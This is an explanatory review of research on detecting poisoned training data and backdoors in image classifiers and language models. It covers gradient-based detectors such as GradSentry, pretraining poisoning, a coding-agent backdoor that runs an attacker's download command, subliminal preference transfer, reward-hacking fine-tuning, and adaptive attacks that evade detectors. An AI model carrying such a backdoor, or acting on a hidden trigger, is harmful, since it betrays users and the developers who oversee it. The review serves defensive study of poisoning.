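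This assumes that the detection network learns the same backdoor as the final model would, which isn't always true. When Guan and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with LF, the ASR was 87% on PreAct-ResNet18, but the attack failed on VGG19. Karayalçin and colleagues left LF out of their study because its ASR was below 5% in every vision transformer they had. A defender who screened the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset with VGG19 might find no sign of a backdoor, then train a ResNet that learns it.

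Similarly, poisoned images that a detector misses may be harmless to the detection network, because it never learned their trigger well, but still affect a different network. Yang and colleagues retrained only a ResNet-18 on their filtered data, and Doan and colleagues retrained the same design they had used for detection, so neither experiment tests a change of architecture.

A defender could screen the data with two different networks and remove every image that either one flags. This would catch backdoors that only one of them learns, but it could double the number of clean images lost. The defender could also train the detection network from scratch even if the final model will be fine-tuned, since most detectors worked better that way. But as Pan and colleagues point out, fine-tuning datasets are often too small for this.

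## Can poisoned text be found in the training data of language models?

Image detectors such as SCR and SCAn search for a target class, but a language model has no classes. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and two correct answers to the same question may have no words in common.

Training a network on the suspect data just to inspect it also takes little compute for a ResNet-18 but a lot for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of poisoning that a defender can measure before fine-tuning starts.

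### Clustering hidden states or gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, first tried four existing defences on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They poisoned 10% of FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions. The most practical defence was CUBE (Cui and colleagues, 2022), which trains a model on the suspect data, records the last hidden state for each sample (the feature values from which the model predicts the next token) and clusters the samples. CUBE cut the attack success rate from at least 95% to zero, but accuracy fell by about three points. Clean and poisoned samples were hard to tell apart because the hidden states of each kind formed two distant clusters.

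GraCeFul, the detector that Wu and colleagues propose, uses gradients instead. A sample's gradient records how the loss on that sample would change if each weight changed. AGPD also uses gradients, but it compares them within a class of images. GraCeFul clusters the whole dataset:

1. For each sample, calculate the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
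2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and keep the 1/64 of the values with the lowest frequencies.
3. Compress these values to 32 numbers per sample.
4. Divide the samples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues argue that a backdoor maps many prompts to one response, and that networks learn such a simple rule faster at low frequencies. However, the order of the matrix's 4,096 columns is arbitrary, so it is unclear what a low frequency means here. GraCeFul's last step also discards clean samples when the dataset contains no poison, and if most of the dataset is poisoned, it discards the clean part and keeps the poison.

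### How GradSentry scores a sample

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, keep the gradient of the output layer but drop the clustering. Their detector gives each sample a score of its own:

1. Calculate the gradient of the output layer for one sample, using the model as it is before fine-tuning. Keep the first eighth of the rows and columns to save computation.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σ₁₆.
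3. Divide each by their sum to get its share, pⱼ.
4. Calculate the normalized entropy of the shares.
5. Choose a threshold from the scores of the whole dataset, and flag every sample above it.

Singular values measure how many independent patterns a matrix contains. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. If one pattern dominates, the first singular value is far larger than the rest. The normalized entropy summarizes this in a number between 0 and 1:

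H̄ = −(1/log k) · Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where k is the number of singular values. Take an example with only four. If their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum gives 0.168. Dividing by log 4, or 1.386, gives a score of 0.12. If all four shares are 0.25, the score is 1.

To set the threshold, GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores. It finds the peak nearest to 0, which should be the clean samples, and the peak nearest to 1, which should be the poisoned ones. The threshold is the score at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, GradSentry uses 0.7.

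Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher because training on one must both preserve the model's normal behaviour on the task and link the trigger to the attacker's response, which should spread the gradient over more patterns. Training on a clean sample should mostly reinforce what the model has already learned.

### Results on question answering

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets, with 3,401 training samples in WebQA and 5,000 in each of the others. Four attacks each poisoned 10% of the data. BadNets (a text version of the image attack) inserts rare tokens such as "cf" into the question, AddSent adds a sentence about a 3D movie, CBA puts trigger words in two parts of the prompt, and StyleBkd rewrites the prompt in the style of the Bible. The table gives recall and F1, averaged over the four attacks.

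| Dataset | CUBE recall / F1 | GraCeFul recall / F1 | GradSentry recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 51.7% | 89.1% / 94.2% | 100% / 71.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 38.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.9% |
| CoQA | 99.3% / 37.0% | 99.6% / 99.8% | 100% / 99.7% |
| NQ | 100% / 53.9% | 99.1% / 99.5% | 100% / 97.6% |

GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 tests, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the remaining data was always zero. But with BadNets on WebQA, its F1 was only 71.5%. When recall is 100%, precision equals F1/(2 − F1), which here is 56%, so GradSentry flagged about 270 clean samples along with the 340 poisoned ones.

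On the same data, GraCeFul missed 39 of the 340 poisoned samples but flagged no clean ones. The samples it missed weren't enough to plant a working backdoor. The fine-tuned models were about equally accurate (39.7% after GradSentry and 39.4% after GraCeFul), so losing 270 clean samples to GradSentry evidently did little harm in this case.

GradSentry took between 99 and 209 seconds per dataset, compared with 194 to 584 for GraCeFul and 249 to 964 for CUBE. At the reported 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, a million short samples would take 6 to 14 hours on one graphics card.

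Zhao and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall was 100% at every rate. Its average F1 was 82% at rates up to 5% and 99% at rates above 50%, while CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less at those higher rates. GradSentry's F1 was lower at low rates because precision falls as poisoned samples become rarer. If it flagged the same share of clean WebQA samples at a poisoning rate of 1%, about nine in ten flagged samples would be clean.

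When the datasets contained no poison, GradSentry removed 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the others. GraCeFul removed between 4% and 48%, and CUBE between 9% and 43%. GradSentry also worked on small samples of FreebaseQA, including one too small for the clustering methods to run on.

There is less evidence for other language models. Zhao and colleagues plotted the scores for six more, including Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and poisoned samples scored higher than clean ones for all six. They don't report recall or F1 for these models. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 for Qwen and Mistral to 0.80 for Vicuna, so the fallback value of 0.7 wouldn't suit every model.

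### Does the score detect a backdoor or a longer answer?

The four attacks use different triggers, but all of them keep the correct answer and add the same invitation to click a malicious link "for more information". The added text is a comma, five words and a web address, about ten tokens in total, while the clean answers to trivia questions are often just a name.

This matters because of how the gradient of the output layer arises. For an answer with T tokens it is

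∇L = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ, for t from 1 to T,

where pₜ lists the probabilities the model gives to each possible token at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the hidden state. Each term is one column times one row, so it is a single pattern. A sum of T such terms can't have more than T singular values above zero. Assuming, as is usual in fine-tuning, that the loss covers only the answer, its length sets a ceiling on GradSentry's score:

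| Tokens in the answer, including any end marker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

On FreebaseQA, GradSentry's best threshold was about 0.756. An answer of eight tokens or fewer can't score that high, whatever it contains. The attack adds enough tokens to make such a score possible. GradSentry could therefore separate poisoned samples from clean ones well even if the trigger had no influence on the score.

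The results by attack fit this explanation. On FreebaseQA, the F1 was 99.8% or 99.9% for all four attacks, although a rare token and a whole prompt in biblical style are very different triggers. The F1 varied much more between datasets, which have different clean answers. GradSentry also computes its scores before fine-tuning, when the model hasn't yet learned any link between trigger and response.

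In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues calculated the same score from other weight matrices in Llama-2-7B. In the last transformer layer, the query, attention-output and feed-forward matrices affect the loss only where the model predicts the answer, so their gradients are also sums over answer tokens. Detection with these matrices reached an F1 between 98.9% and 99.9%, using the best threshold for each. The key and value matrices of the same layer also process the question, so their gradients include contributions from question tokens. The best F1 with these two matrices was 83.7% and 93.2%.

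Zhao and colleagues attribute the output layer's success to its position at the end of the network, where the backdoor changes the response. Answer length explains the differences within one layer better than position does, though the evidence for this is indirect and comes from one model. Length only limits how high an answer can score, so a long answer can still score low if one pattern dominates its gradient.

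One direct test would be to add a harmless ten-token sentence to some clean answers and check whether GradSentry flags them. Another would be to use a backdoor that replaces the answer with a wrong one of the same length. Zhao and colleagues report neither test. Their test against an attacker who knows the detector doesn't answer the question either, because that attack keeps the added sentence. GraCeFul's original tests used the same kind of addition, so they leave the same question unanswered.

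Some backdoors would certainly escape GradSentry's fallback threshold. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues built some backdoored models that classify prompts and label a harmful prompt "safe" when the trigger is present. An answer of one token and an end marker can't score above 0.25, which is too low to be flagged. Long chat responses would pose the opposite problem, since clean samples could also score high and the added sentence would be a small part of the response.

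### Poison in pretraining text

GradSentry covers only fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token of a document, so nearly every document is long enough to reach the maximum score. Pretraining also uses far more text, and an attacker may need to poison very little of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger followed by several hundred random tokens, which were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

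For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If clean documents had the same average length, the dataset would contain about 155 million of them. A detector with an FPR of 1% would then flag about 1.5 million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues also varied how the poison was spread over mini-batches. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed more poisoned samples into each mini-batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Scattering the poison at random, so that a mini-batch rarely contains more than one poisoned sample, therefore helps the attacker and is also the hardest case for a detector that compares samples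 within a mini-batch.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Developers train a pretrained model further to make it a useful assistant, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive that training.

In an October 2026 study of coding agents, Hu and colleagues from Anthropic, UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois and other institutions pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The two triggers were a string of rare characters and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include.

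For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once:

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 runs succeeds, not the success rate of a single run. The average rate per run must be at least about 8%, but it could be much higher. The backdoor clearly survived clean training. At the largest size, the file-path rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

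Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration, but three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are not enough to predict how the trend continues in much larger commercial models. The number of documents needed also depends on the backdoor, so 250 should not be treated as a general constant. That many sufficed for gibberish, but in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

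Poisoned text can be hard to filter when it is written as ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues compared transcripts in which an agent obeys the trigger with prose that states the rule, such as a software changelog mentioning that a certain path now runs a certain command. With the file-path trigger at the largest size, the prose had a success rate of 92.7% and the transcripts 3.2%. The prose has no chat format that a filter could detect, and the file path isn't a rare string. A filter would also need near-perfect recall. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the dataset held about 500,000 poisoned documents, so a filter that caught 99.5% of them would leave 2,500.

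### Can another language model spot the poison by reading it?

A defender could give the training data to a language model and ask it to flag anything suspicious. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested this with GPT-5.1-mini as the judge. In a dataset with a standard backdoor triggered by the word "BadMagick", the judge flagged every poisoned sample and 6% of the clean ones. In another test, the researchers mixed 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice samples with 1,035 that carried a hidden code. A GPT-5 judge given the code separated them perfectly.

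The same approach failed against their own attack. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. Then they removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers look harmless, such as one that explains an API as "A software intermediary", but other models fine-tuned on them still picked up the preference. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourite, even after a random tenth of the data was removed.

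When the judge had no details of the attack, it flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned samples, compared with 7.8% of the samples in a clean dataset. With a full description of the attack and its target, it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples. Having another model rewrite every answer helped more, but GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time.

Two features of the experiments limit what these low detection rates show. First, Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove any sample it flagged as suspicious, so the judge was tested on data that the same model had cleared. A real attacker could do this too, but the result doesn't show how well a different or stronger judge would do. Second, the main datasets were entirely poisoned. Removing 6% of such a dataset leaves only poisoned samples, and detectors like Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, which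 also failed, had no clean samples to separate from the poisoned ones.

Their backdoor test is closer to a mixed batch, with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean samples. The models favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and the effect survived both the informed judge and the rewriting. The strength of this kind of attack depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depend on the absolute number of poisoned samples. It is therefore more dangerous when a developer takes a whole dataset from one source than when an attacker can add a few documents to the web.

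Gradients may reveal poisoning that people miss when they read the data. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported in *GhostBusters* that their method, GradDiff, can identify the hidden trait in these datasets without being told what to look for. Identifying the trait would warn the defender about the dataset, but wouldn't by itself show which samples are poisoned.

Inspecting one delivery of data separately from the rest can also mislead a defender. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with a prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When the poisoned examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest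 were clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate under the same cheating prompt rose to 16%.

Clarke and colleagues explain that when the task and the trigger always occur together, the model tends to associate the behaviour with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger leads it to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. So a defender who trains a test model on a suspicious delivery alone might find nothing, then create the backdoor by merging the delivery with clean data. The effect was modest in this example, and the experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets.

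### Looking for the trigger without the data

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. Hughes and colleagues study a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about but not whether the model has a backdoor. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

A simple method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

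But Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on the list, so their result shows that a defender can recognize the trigger once it is a candidate, not that the defender will think of it. Trying each token individually is feasible, but a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10 billion pairs, and some of the triggers in the benchmark are a style of writing or the mention of a person. If the defender does find a trigger and later gets access to the training data, they could easily find the poisoned samples by searching for it.

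### Poison spread over many contributors

In federated learning, contributors train a shared model on their own devices and send back only the changes to its weights, so the developer never sees the samples. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses poisoned samples scattered through the data in this setting. Zhao and colleagues cite it among gradient-based defences, but *GradSentry* gives no results for it.

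Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, propose training several small models at once, each on updates from a different random group of contributors. If one model drifts away from the others, the developer examines the contributors who trained it. Suppose a share p of contributors are malicious and shift their updates by b, and all updates otherwise vary by the same amount V. After one round with n updates per model and step size η, the expected squared distance between two models is

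(2η²/n) · [p(1 − p)‖b‖² + V].

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the poison, which arises because one group may happen to include more malicious contributors than another. It is largest, at 0.25‖b‖², when half of the contributors are malicious. When 1% are malicious, it is only about 0.01‖b‖², which ordinary variation can easily hide. Malicious contributors can hide it further if their updates vary less than those of honest contributors.

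Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 contributors and three models. When a fifth of the contributors took part in each round, the method's AUC against a backdoor was about 0.75 to 0.9, compared with about 0.55 to 0.7 for two older methods once their scores had settled. Against attackers who shift the model slowly over many rounds, its AUC was only 0.3 to 0.45, worse than guessing. The training data was also very simple, with prompts such as "Once upon a time" and three fixed trigger phrases. The method identifies suspicious contributors, not individual samples. A contributor with a few poisoned texts among thousands of clean ones would have to run a detector such as GradSentry on their own device to keep the clean texts.

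## How well does detection hold against an attacker who knows the detector?

Most of the attacks in the earlier tests weren't designed to defeat the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and changes the attack to evade it. Defenders should expect adaptive attacks because researchers publish their detectors, often with code. Every detector relies on a particular difference between poisoned and clean samples, and an attacker can try to remove that difference.

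### What each kind of detector assumes

| Detector | Assumption about poisoned samples | Attack that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning without retraining | They activate neurons that clean samples leave quiet | Pruning-aware attack | Clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor failed |
| ABL | The network learns them first | Narcissus | TPR of 0% |
| TeCo | Their predictions withstand some corruptions much better than others | SSBA with altered training | AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 |
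| Beatrix | Their features stand out from those of their class | Adap-Blend | TPR of 41%, compared with 96% for ordinary Blended |
| ASSET | Their loss rises while the loss on clean samples stays low | Noise computed against the detector | Average TPR fell from 96% to 67% |
| RPP | Their predictions barely change when noise is added to the image | Weaker trigger, more poisoned samples | TPR of 47% to nearly 100%, depending on class sizes |

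These attackers don't all have the same powers. The attackers who target pruning and TeCo control the victim's training, which a data contributor can't do. Retraining the network after pruning, known as fine-pruning, can still weaken the backdoor from the pruning-aware attack. Narcissus doesn't target ABL specifically.

### When poisoned features blend in

Beatrix, SCAn, SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures all depend on latent separability, the assumption that a trained network gives poisoned and clean samples distinguishable features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) built two counterexamples to this assumption, the backdoor attacks Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which evaded existing detectors that look for separate groups of features.

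The tests by Yang and colleagues show how much difference this makes. They ran both ordinary Blended and Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Detector | TPR, Blended | TPR, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| SCAn | 96.4% | Didn't find the poisoned class |
| Beatrix | 96.2% | 40.8% |
| SPECTRE, given the target class | 99.8% | 83.4% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 0% |
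| PSBD | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| AGPD | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Adap-Blend defeats some feature-based detectors but doesn't make poisoned samples undetectable. PSBD, which uses dropout, and AGPD, which uses gradients, were almost unaffected. SCR uses the network's features but still found 98.6% of the poisoned samples. The attack therefore seems to hide poisoned samples within the ordinary variation of their class, and they become detectable again once SCR subtracts that variation.

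Confusion training doesn't look for separate groups of features, so its result probably has another cause. Yang and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 98.6% for it against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-100, and *RPP* reports 86.7% on CIFAR-10.

How much an adaptive attack weakens a detector also depends on the data. *RPP* reports that on balanced CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures found 91.8% of the samples poisoned by Blended and 83.6% of those poisoned by the adaptive attack Adap-Blend. When the target class had twice as many images as each other class, detection fell to 57.9% for Blended and 16.1% for Adap-Blend.

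### Attacks computed against ASSET

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against two attackers who add noise to the poisoned images so that the detector gives them a low loss. Both attackers know the datasets and the procedure, but only the white-box attacker knows the network designs. The grey-box attacker prepares the noise on a ResNet-18, while the defender uses a VGG-16. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent is another clean-label attack.

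| Attack | TPR, ordinary attack | TPR, white-box | TPR, grey-box | White-box ASR, unfiltered | White-box ASR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 60.6% | 99.7% | 93.1% | 58.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| WaNet | 90.7% | 65.3% | 83.4% | 41.2% | 11.4% |
| SSBA | 95.6% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% |
| LC | 96.2% | 41.4% | 98.6% | 95.6% | 20.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6% | 85.4% | 96.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
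| Narcissus | 92.0% | 36.0% | 100% | 25.3% | 5.5% |

The white-box attacker did the most damage with BadNets. ASSET missed about 985 of the 2,500 poisoned images, compared with 13 before, and the backdoor still worked on most triggered inputs after filtering.

For several other attacks, evading the detector also weakened the backdoor. The noise that hid the Narcissus images lowered their attack success rate without filtering from 99.7% to 25.3%, and WaNet's fell from 99.4% to 41.2%. Judging an attack only by the detector's low true positive rate therefore overstates the attacker's success.

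Attackers who didn't know the defender's network were barely harder to detect than ordinary ones. The average TPR was 95.5% in this grey-box test, compared with 95.8% for the ordinary attacks, and the ASR after filtering was below 9% in every case. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the network design secret removes much of the risk. However, the reported false positive rate against Sleeper Agent was 47.1%, yet clean accuracy after filtering didn't change, which would be surprising if ASSET had really discarded nearly half of the clean images.

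Pan and colleagues also used the flagged images to make the model unlearn the backdoor. This lowered the white-box ASR to at most 3.2% for all seven attacks, but unlearning depends on the flags being mostly correct. Against LC, ASSET had wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images, and unlearning reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 71%.

These attackers computed their noise against a fixed copy of the detector, and Pan and colleagues then trained a new detector on the altered data. An attacker who anticipated the retraining might do better, so the results don't show the worst case.

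### What SCR and GradSentry assume

SCR assumes that the poisoned samples share one shift in feature space and that this shift makes their class stand out from the others. Adap-Blend and TaCT were designed against older detectors, so they don't break this assumption. On CIFAR-10, SCR still found nearly all the samples that each attack poisoned, but its false positive rate rose from 1.1% for ordinary Blended to 3.6% for Adap-Blend and 5.9% for TaCT. Yang and colleagues separately evaluate an attack designed against SCR, and their threat model excludes attackers with several targets.

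GradSentry relies on the assumption that a poisoned text sample's gradient spreads over more patterns than a clean one's. Zhao and colleagues test it against "gradient dilution", an attack that targets this assumption, and discuss a possible stronger attack. But gradient dilution keeps the sentence that their other attacks add to the answer, so the test doesn't show whether the detector is responding mainly to longer answers.

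### Does a perfect detector exist?

Success against known attacks doesn't guarantee success against the next one, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Le Cam's bound puts the lowest possible error at ½ · (1 − ‖P₁ − P₂‖_TV), and Pan and colleagues use it to argue that a perfect detector exists if poisoned and clean samples never coincide. For a finite set of possible images, the total variation distance is

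‖P₁ − P₂‖_TV = ½ · Σₓ |P₁(x) − P₂(x)|,

where P₁(x) and P₂(x) are the probabilities of image x among clean and poisoned samples. If no image can occur in both groups, the perfect detector simply flags every image that can occur only among poisoned samples.

Poisoned and clean images can overlap even if every trigger shifts the distribution of images. Pan and colleagues say that every trigger does cause such a shift and conclude that the two groups don't overlap. But a faint brightness ramp, like the one Barni and colleagues used, could also appear in an ordinary photograph because of the lighting.

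Suppose 2% of the clean gull photographs in a bird dataset carry a photographer's watermark, and an attacker uses the same watermark as a trigger on other gull photographs. If the clean and poisoned photographs are otherwise identical, their total variation distance is 0.98. The best rule flags every watermarked gull photograph. It misses no poisoned photographs and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, so its average error across the two groups is 1%, the lowest possible.

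That average gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. With 100 poisoned and 9,900 clean gull photographs, the rule would flag 100 poisoned and 198 clean images. Even the best possible detector would therefore flag about two clean images for every poisoned one.

### Why the data alone can't identify it

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. In the case of the gull photographs, an attacker may have added watermarks to 1% of the images, or a photographer may have contributed the same images with the watermarks already on them. The files would be identical, so a detector that sees only the files must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in at least one.

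This doesn't contradict Le Cam's bound. The bound assumes that the clean distribution P₁ and the poisoned distribution P₂ are known, whereas a defender with only the suspect data sees samples from their mixture,

P = (1 − p) · P₁ + p · P₂,

where p is the poisoning rate. The mixture doesn't determine its parts. It is always possible that p is zero and every sample is clean, in which case P₁ equals P. So a perfect detector may exist, but the defender can't identify it from the data alone.

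A clean reference set helps because it provides samples from P₁. This is one reason ASSET, SCR and confusion training require one. But a small set can leave out rare features. If a natural feature occurs in 0.1% of clean images, a random set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not including it, and a set of 300 has a 74% chance. The defender could then mistake that feature for a trigger.

Defenders without such a set must make an assumption about the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues assume it is the strongest feature in the training data and derive a detector with guarantees under that condition. These guarantees do not cover an attacker whose trigger is weaker than some natural feature.

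### What RPP guarantees about false alarms

*RPP* offers two guarantees for detecting poisoned training data, including datasets with very unequal class sizes. Its detector trains a network on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and measures how far the class probabilities move:

ΔP(x) = E_ε[maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + ε)|],

where pₖ is the probability of class k and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The tests estimate this average from three noisy copies of each image. A low score marks a poisoned sample, since a strong trigger should keep the prediction stable.

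The first guarantee limits the false positive rate. The defender scores n clean calibration images, arranges the scores in order and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold, with k = ⌈α(n + 1)⌉. The false positive rate is then at most

α + 1/(n + 1).

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, k is 6. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%, just under the 6.0% bound. At that rate, a dataset with 49,500 clean images would still produce about 2,900 false alarms.

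The 5.9% is an average over possible calibration sets. The rate varies between sets, following a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and exceeds 10% for about one set in 17. In a check on clean CIFAR-10 images kept out of training, *RPP* reports 95th percentiles of 4.0% to 5.5% for sets of 100, well below the 10% expected from the beta distribution. *RPP* does not explain the difference.

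On the suspect training data, the false positive rate often exceeded the bound. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. Part of the gap seems to come from class sizes, since the range was 3.0% to 12.4% when the calibration images had the same mix of classes as the training set.

Class sizes can't explain all of it, because the rate was 19.6% for Narcissus even on balanced data. The theorem requires the scores to be comparable, but the network trains on the suspect images and not on the calibration images, so their scores may have different distributions even if all the images come from the same source.

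### What RPP proves about detection

The second guarantee concerns the poisoned samples. The theorem states that detection is certain if the trigger δ is large enough:

‖δ‖₂ ≥ R, where R = σ · [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the trigger's change to the image, and p is the probability that the network gives to the target class when the trigger is present. The tests set ζ, an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, equal to the threshold. The value q is an upper limit on the chance that the network assigns the image, with noise but no trigger, to the target class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

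The theorem assumes that noise lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image. The assumption held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned samples in a CIFAR-10 test with four attacks. The work also excludes attacks with several triggers or targets.

However, the proof supports the reverse statement. It derives a lower limit on the score,

ΔP(x + δ) ≥ p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and concludes that if a sample's score is below the threshold, its trigger must be at least R in size. A large trigger is therefore necessary for detection, but the proof doesn't show that it is sufficient.

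If σ is 1, p is 0.99, q is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.05, then R is about 2.8. A trigger of size 2 gives a score of at least 0.99 − 0.76 = 0.23. This is above the threshold, so the detector will miss it. For a trigger of size 4, the lower limit is slightly negative, so the score could be above or below 0.05. The result therefore identifies only triggers that the detector must miss.

The experimental results are stronger than the proof. For BadNets triggers with a size of at least 0.8, the TPR on CIFAR-10 was between 90.4% and 99.9%. Two adaptive attacks then targeted the assumption that poisoned predictions stay stable. One used triggers smaller than 0.8 and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep the backdoor effective. The other used cover samples. The table compares them with ordinary BadNets:

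| Size of the largest class relative to the others | TPR, ordinary BadNets | TPR, smaller trigger | TPR, cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98.5% | 99.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 times | 96.7% | 92.0% | 81.5% |
| 100 times | 100% | 71.0% | 61.8% |
| 200 times | 83.3% | 46.5% | 59.7% |

The detector withstood both attacks fairly well on balanced data but not on very unbalanced data, which is the setting *RPP* proposes it for. *RPP* doesn't claim that the detector is robust against all adaptive attacks.

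The largest dataset in these tests was SVHN, with about 73,000 small images of house numbers before the researchers reduced some classes to create the imbalance. The largest network was the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which they tested on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 13,000 training images.

### Limiting the damage without finding the samples

A defender can also try to prove that a few poisoned samples won't change the model's predictions, even without finding those samples. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, divides the training set into parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. An altered label affects only one model, so nine altered labels can change at most nine votes. Each changed vote can reduce the winning class's lead by two, so nine altered labels can't change the prediction if that lead is more than 18 votes.

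*RPP* reports a test of this method with 50 models on CIFAR-10. On balanced data, predictions for 56.2% of the test images were both correct and provably safe against nine altered labels. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, the share fell to 14.8%. Nine labels are 0.018% of the dataset and well under the 25 images that Narcissus needs.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates a region containing every set of weights that training could produce if an attacker altered up to n samples in each mini-batch. If all the weights in that region give the same prediction, the attacker can't change that prediction. The method doesn't require training many models, and it applies to gradient descent and related algorithms. It covers attackers who can change samples only slightly and attackers who can insert anything,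 and assumes they know the data, the architecture and the training settings.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0. Each mini-batch has four samples, and the attacker can replace one. Every clean sample has the gradient w − 0.5, training limits each gradient to between −1 and 1, and the step size is 0.4.

1. In the first step, the three clean gradients are −0.5 and the fourth can be anything from −1 to 1. The average lies between −0.625 and −0.125, so the new weight lies between 0.05 and 0.25.
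2. In the second step, the clean gradients depend on the weight from the first. They lie between −0.45 and −0.25, so the average lies between −0.588 and 0.063.
3. Combining the lowest weight with the highest gradient, and the highest weight with the lowest gradient, gives a final range of 0.025 to 0.485.

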